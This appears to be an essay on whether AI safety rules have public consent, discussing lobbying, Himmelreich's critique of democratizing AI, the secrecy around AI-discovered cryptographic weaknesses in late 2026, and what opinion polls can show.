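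Suppose a testing rule would cost five developers $200 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $3 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion. But hardly anyone would give up an evening to defend $10, while each company would spend $5 million on lobbyists to avoid losing $200 million. The model providers' separate workshops on the European code of practice gave them a similar advantage over the public.

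The conclusion doesn't favour private talks, however, because those companies would take part in them too. A review of *Secret Government* from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, lists protection against capture by special interests among the benefits of openness. The book itself defends closed deliberation only if legislators answer to an outside check and participants are chosen under special rules. Negotiations between developers and governments have rarely met either condition.

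Choosing participants by lot addresses the second premise more directly, because a company cannot place its lobbyists on the panel. It can still influence the panel by choosing the question or the experts, as Meta did by choosing the subject.

### Consent through elections

Voters already choose the people who make laws, which suggests a simpler objection to panels and consultations.

1. A rule has the consent of the public if an elected government made it and voters can remove that government.
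2. Elected governments already have the power to regulate AI developers.
3. Further public deliberation is therefore unnecessary for consent.

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, has developed the fullest version of this view. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from design to use. He gives five reasons:

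- The demand has a weak basis, because these decisions do not call for the kind of legitimacy that direct participation supplies.
- It duplicates what existing institutions do.
- Participation uses up time and money, which can itself create injustice.
- Participants can overlook moral problems and create new ones.
- Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

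He would rather make government agencies more democratic than add new forums beside them.

If a company consults the public on every model, retired people and paid campaigners will respond more often than people with two jobs. A well-run agency could protect those workers without asking them to give up an evening a week. Panels chosen by lot reduce this imbalance, particularly if they pay their members, but they can deal with only a few questions a year.

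In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight plausible-sounding sceptical arguments about democratizing AI that they consider misconceptions. They accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks and that people still disagree about what the phrase means. Some companies use it to mean giving everyone access to AI. *Democratizing AI*, an article from New Global Politics, treats access as at best a partial success, because democracy also requires a fair and equal way of making collective decisions. For example, a person with a free chatbot on her phone may have no influence over how its developer tests it.

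Himmelreich's case is strong where a legislature has acted. Californians elected the people who passed SB 53, so that law did not need a panel to be legitimate. But no legislature voted on the White House accord of 2026 or on the Pentagon's terms for Claude. Having the power to regulate is different from having used it, and voters cannot easily punish a government for a bargain whose terms they have never seen. If elections are the source of consent, Himmelreich's argument favours statutes over private pledges.

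It also leaves out people who cannot vote in American elections. A dangerous American model could harm residents of Kenya or Brazil as badly as it could harm Americans, but to them the elected US government is another outsider making decisions about their lives.

### A secret about cryptography

Some knowledge could do great harm if it were public. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

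The companies did not name any algorithm, withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and restricted access to the findings. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when".

The reason for secrecy is that anyone who had the method might be able to read private messages or forge signatures before the owners of vulnerable systems could replace them. Anthropic has published some such work. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

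The political theorist Dennis Thompson holds that a democracy can justify a secret if the secret is necessary and the rule for keeping it was open to public judgement. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People’s Right to Know and State Secrecy*, defends a similar position. Her article quotes Thompson's name for the second condition, "second order publicity about first order secrecy". Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, quotes a fuller version that Thompson wrote with Amy Gutmann. It has three requirements:

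1. Only the details of a policy are secret, and the policy itself is public.
2. Citizens know that somebody is keeping the details secret.
3. Citizens have a chance to judge the policy in advance, and to review the details after officials have carried it out.

The companies now meet the second requirement, since anyone can read that they are withholding something. Before December they did not, because the existence of the weaknesses was itself hidden. Theorists call this a deep secret, as opposed to a shallow secret, where people know that something is being withheld. The dates are also secret, so outsiders cannot tell how long the weaknesses remained a deep secret.

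Policy on disclosing security flaws is partly public. Security researchers have openly debated how to disclose flaws for decades, and the usual practice is to tell whoever can fix the flaw and publish later. In 2017 the US government also published its procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws that its agencies find. Both arrangements suit a faulty program whose maker can fix it, but mathematics that much of the world uses has no single owner, and replacing it can take years if someone finds a weakness. Nobody had publicly debated a rule under which two companies and one government would decide how much everyone else learned about such a weakness. This gap is not unusual, since Thompson (2004) notes in *Democratic Secrecy* that the US rules for classifying information were themselves secret until fairly recently.

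The arrangement is weakest on later review, because the companies gave no date for publishing the details. They plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, but publishing then could still harm hospitals and small firms that move more slowly. The companies could instead tie publication to how many important systems have switched, or let independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence.

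By Thompson's standard, the companies were therefore probably justified in withholding the method in December, but they and the government still owe the public a rule for such cases. The companies would pass Kant's publicity test more easily because they have already more or less announced their principle.

Sagar doubts that a test like Thompson's can restrain anyone. Officials cannot publicly calculate the harm a disclosure would do without making the disclosure. The people who keep the secret therefore judge whether it is necessary, which he compares to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". Even giving reasons can be dangerous, because naming the weak algorithm would tell attackers where to look, and they could use their own AI models to study it. A company exaggerating a minor result could use the same excuse.

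An outside check can meet part of this objection. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that an agency's refusal to confirm whether a document exists can be legitimate if the public has discussed the permitted grounds for refusal and there are procedural checks. But verifying the discovery does not provide oversight of how its holders use it. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could have its own reason to prolong the secrecy. Its advice to replace the old cryptography quickly is evidence against that suspicion.

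Mokrosinska's argument also applies better to governments than to companies. She holds that citizens can authorise a policy without knowing its details, because they accept the authority of the institution that makes it, within limits they have set. Voters have given some of this authority to officials but none to Anthropic or OpenAI. The companies' claim to keep the secret depends on whether secrecy is necessary and whether the government consents.

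This secrecy harms ordinary users less than one might expect, because the advice to adopt post-quantum cryptography is the same whichever algorithm is weak, but it does make the danger harder for them to judge. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two official notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both could be true if the main danger is to government secrets that must stay safe for decades, but outsiders cannot check this without details of the flaws.

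### What polls can show

If a technology needs strong public support, polls are the obvious way to measure that support, and several in 2026 found widespread unease about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September survey of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

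These samples are good enough to show that a government can't truthfully claim that most Americans are happy with the current pace. AP-NORC also found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, which is a problem for the argument that elections supply consent. People can distrust both parties and still accept the laws they pass, but it is hard to interpret their votes as approval of either party's AI policy.

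People can be uneasy about AI without consenting to any particular rule. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed about 1,300 American adults in the spring and again in the summer. It shows that fewer people have an opinion as the questions get closer to a real decision.

| Question | Main answers | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Has the government done enough to regulate AI? (summer) | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% | 1% |
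| What effect will AI have on the country over ten years? (summer) | Negative 39%, equal 35%, positive 18% | 8% |
| What effect will AI have on competition with China? (spring) | Negative 43%, equal 22%, positive 5% | 30% |
| Who should lead on regulating AI? (spring) | Federal government 52%, states 15% | 33% |

Almost everyone had a view on whether there was enough regulation, but a third had no view on who should regulate. Congress faces a similar question as it considers a bill to override state laws on AI development. A legislator can learn very little about how to vote on that bill from the two-thirds support for more regulation.

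Some answers also change quickly. Opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. When the same people were asked about AI's effect on the country in spring and again in summer, the correlation between their answers was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position, and 0 that the first answers did not help predict the second. Some people may have learned something in between, while others probably never had a firm opinion. The share who thought the government had done too little was steadier, at 65% and then 68%.

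Most polls also don't make people choose between competing goals. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents could rate all of these as important, but a negotiator has to know which one they would give up, and how much of it.

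GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame a question, whom they ask and when. In 2025 an Ipsos poll found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found far more people concerned about AI than excited by it. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a follow-up with 500 adults, which suggested that people had different things in mind when they heard "AI", so someone thinking of a map application and someone thinking of a robot army can give opposite answers without disagreeing.

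Campaigners take advantage of this uncertainty. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) claims that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", which goes well beyond what CBS found. On the other side is ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. Its *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacks a survey by Blue Rose Research because the survey's last slide identified which messages about AI most increased support for Democrats. ITIF is right that this purpose is a reason to check the questions carefully, but it does not prove that the answers were false.

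A questionnaire can come closer to deliberation if it informs people first. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefed respondents before asking for their views, including examples of AI programs that had broken regulations or treated some groups unfairly. Respondents to such a survey have at least considered the same facts. However, whoever writes the briefing can bias the results, and respondents still cannot question an expert or hear how other people would answer.

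To find out whether the public accepts a testing rule, a survey would have to describe the actual rule, such as 45 days of government testing before release, along with its likely cost and the best case against it. It would then have to ask the same people again some months later. No poll described here did this, so none of them can show whether the public has consented to a particular safety commitment.
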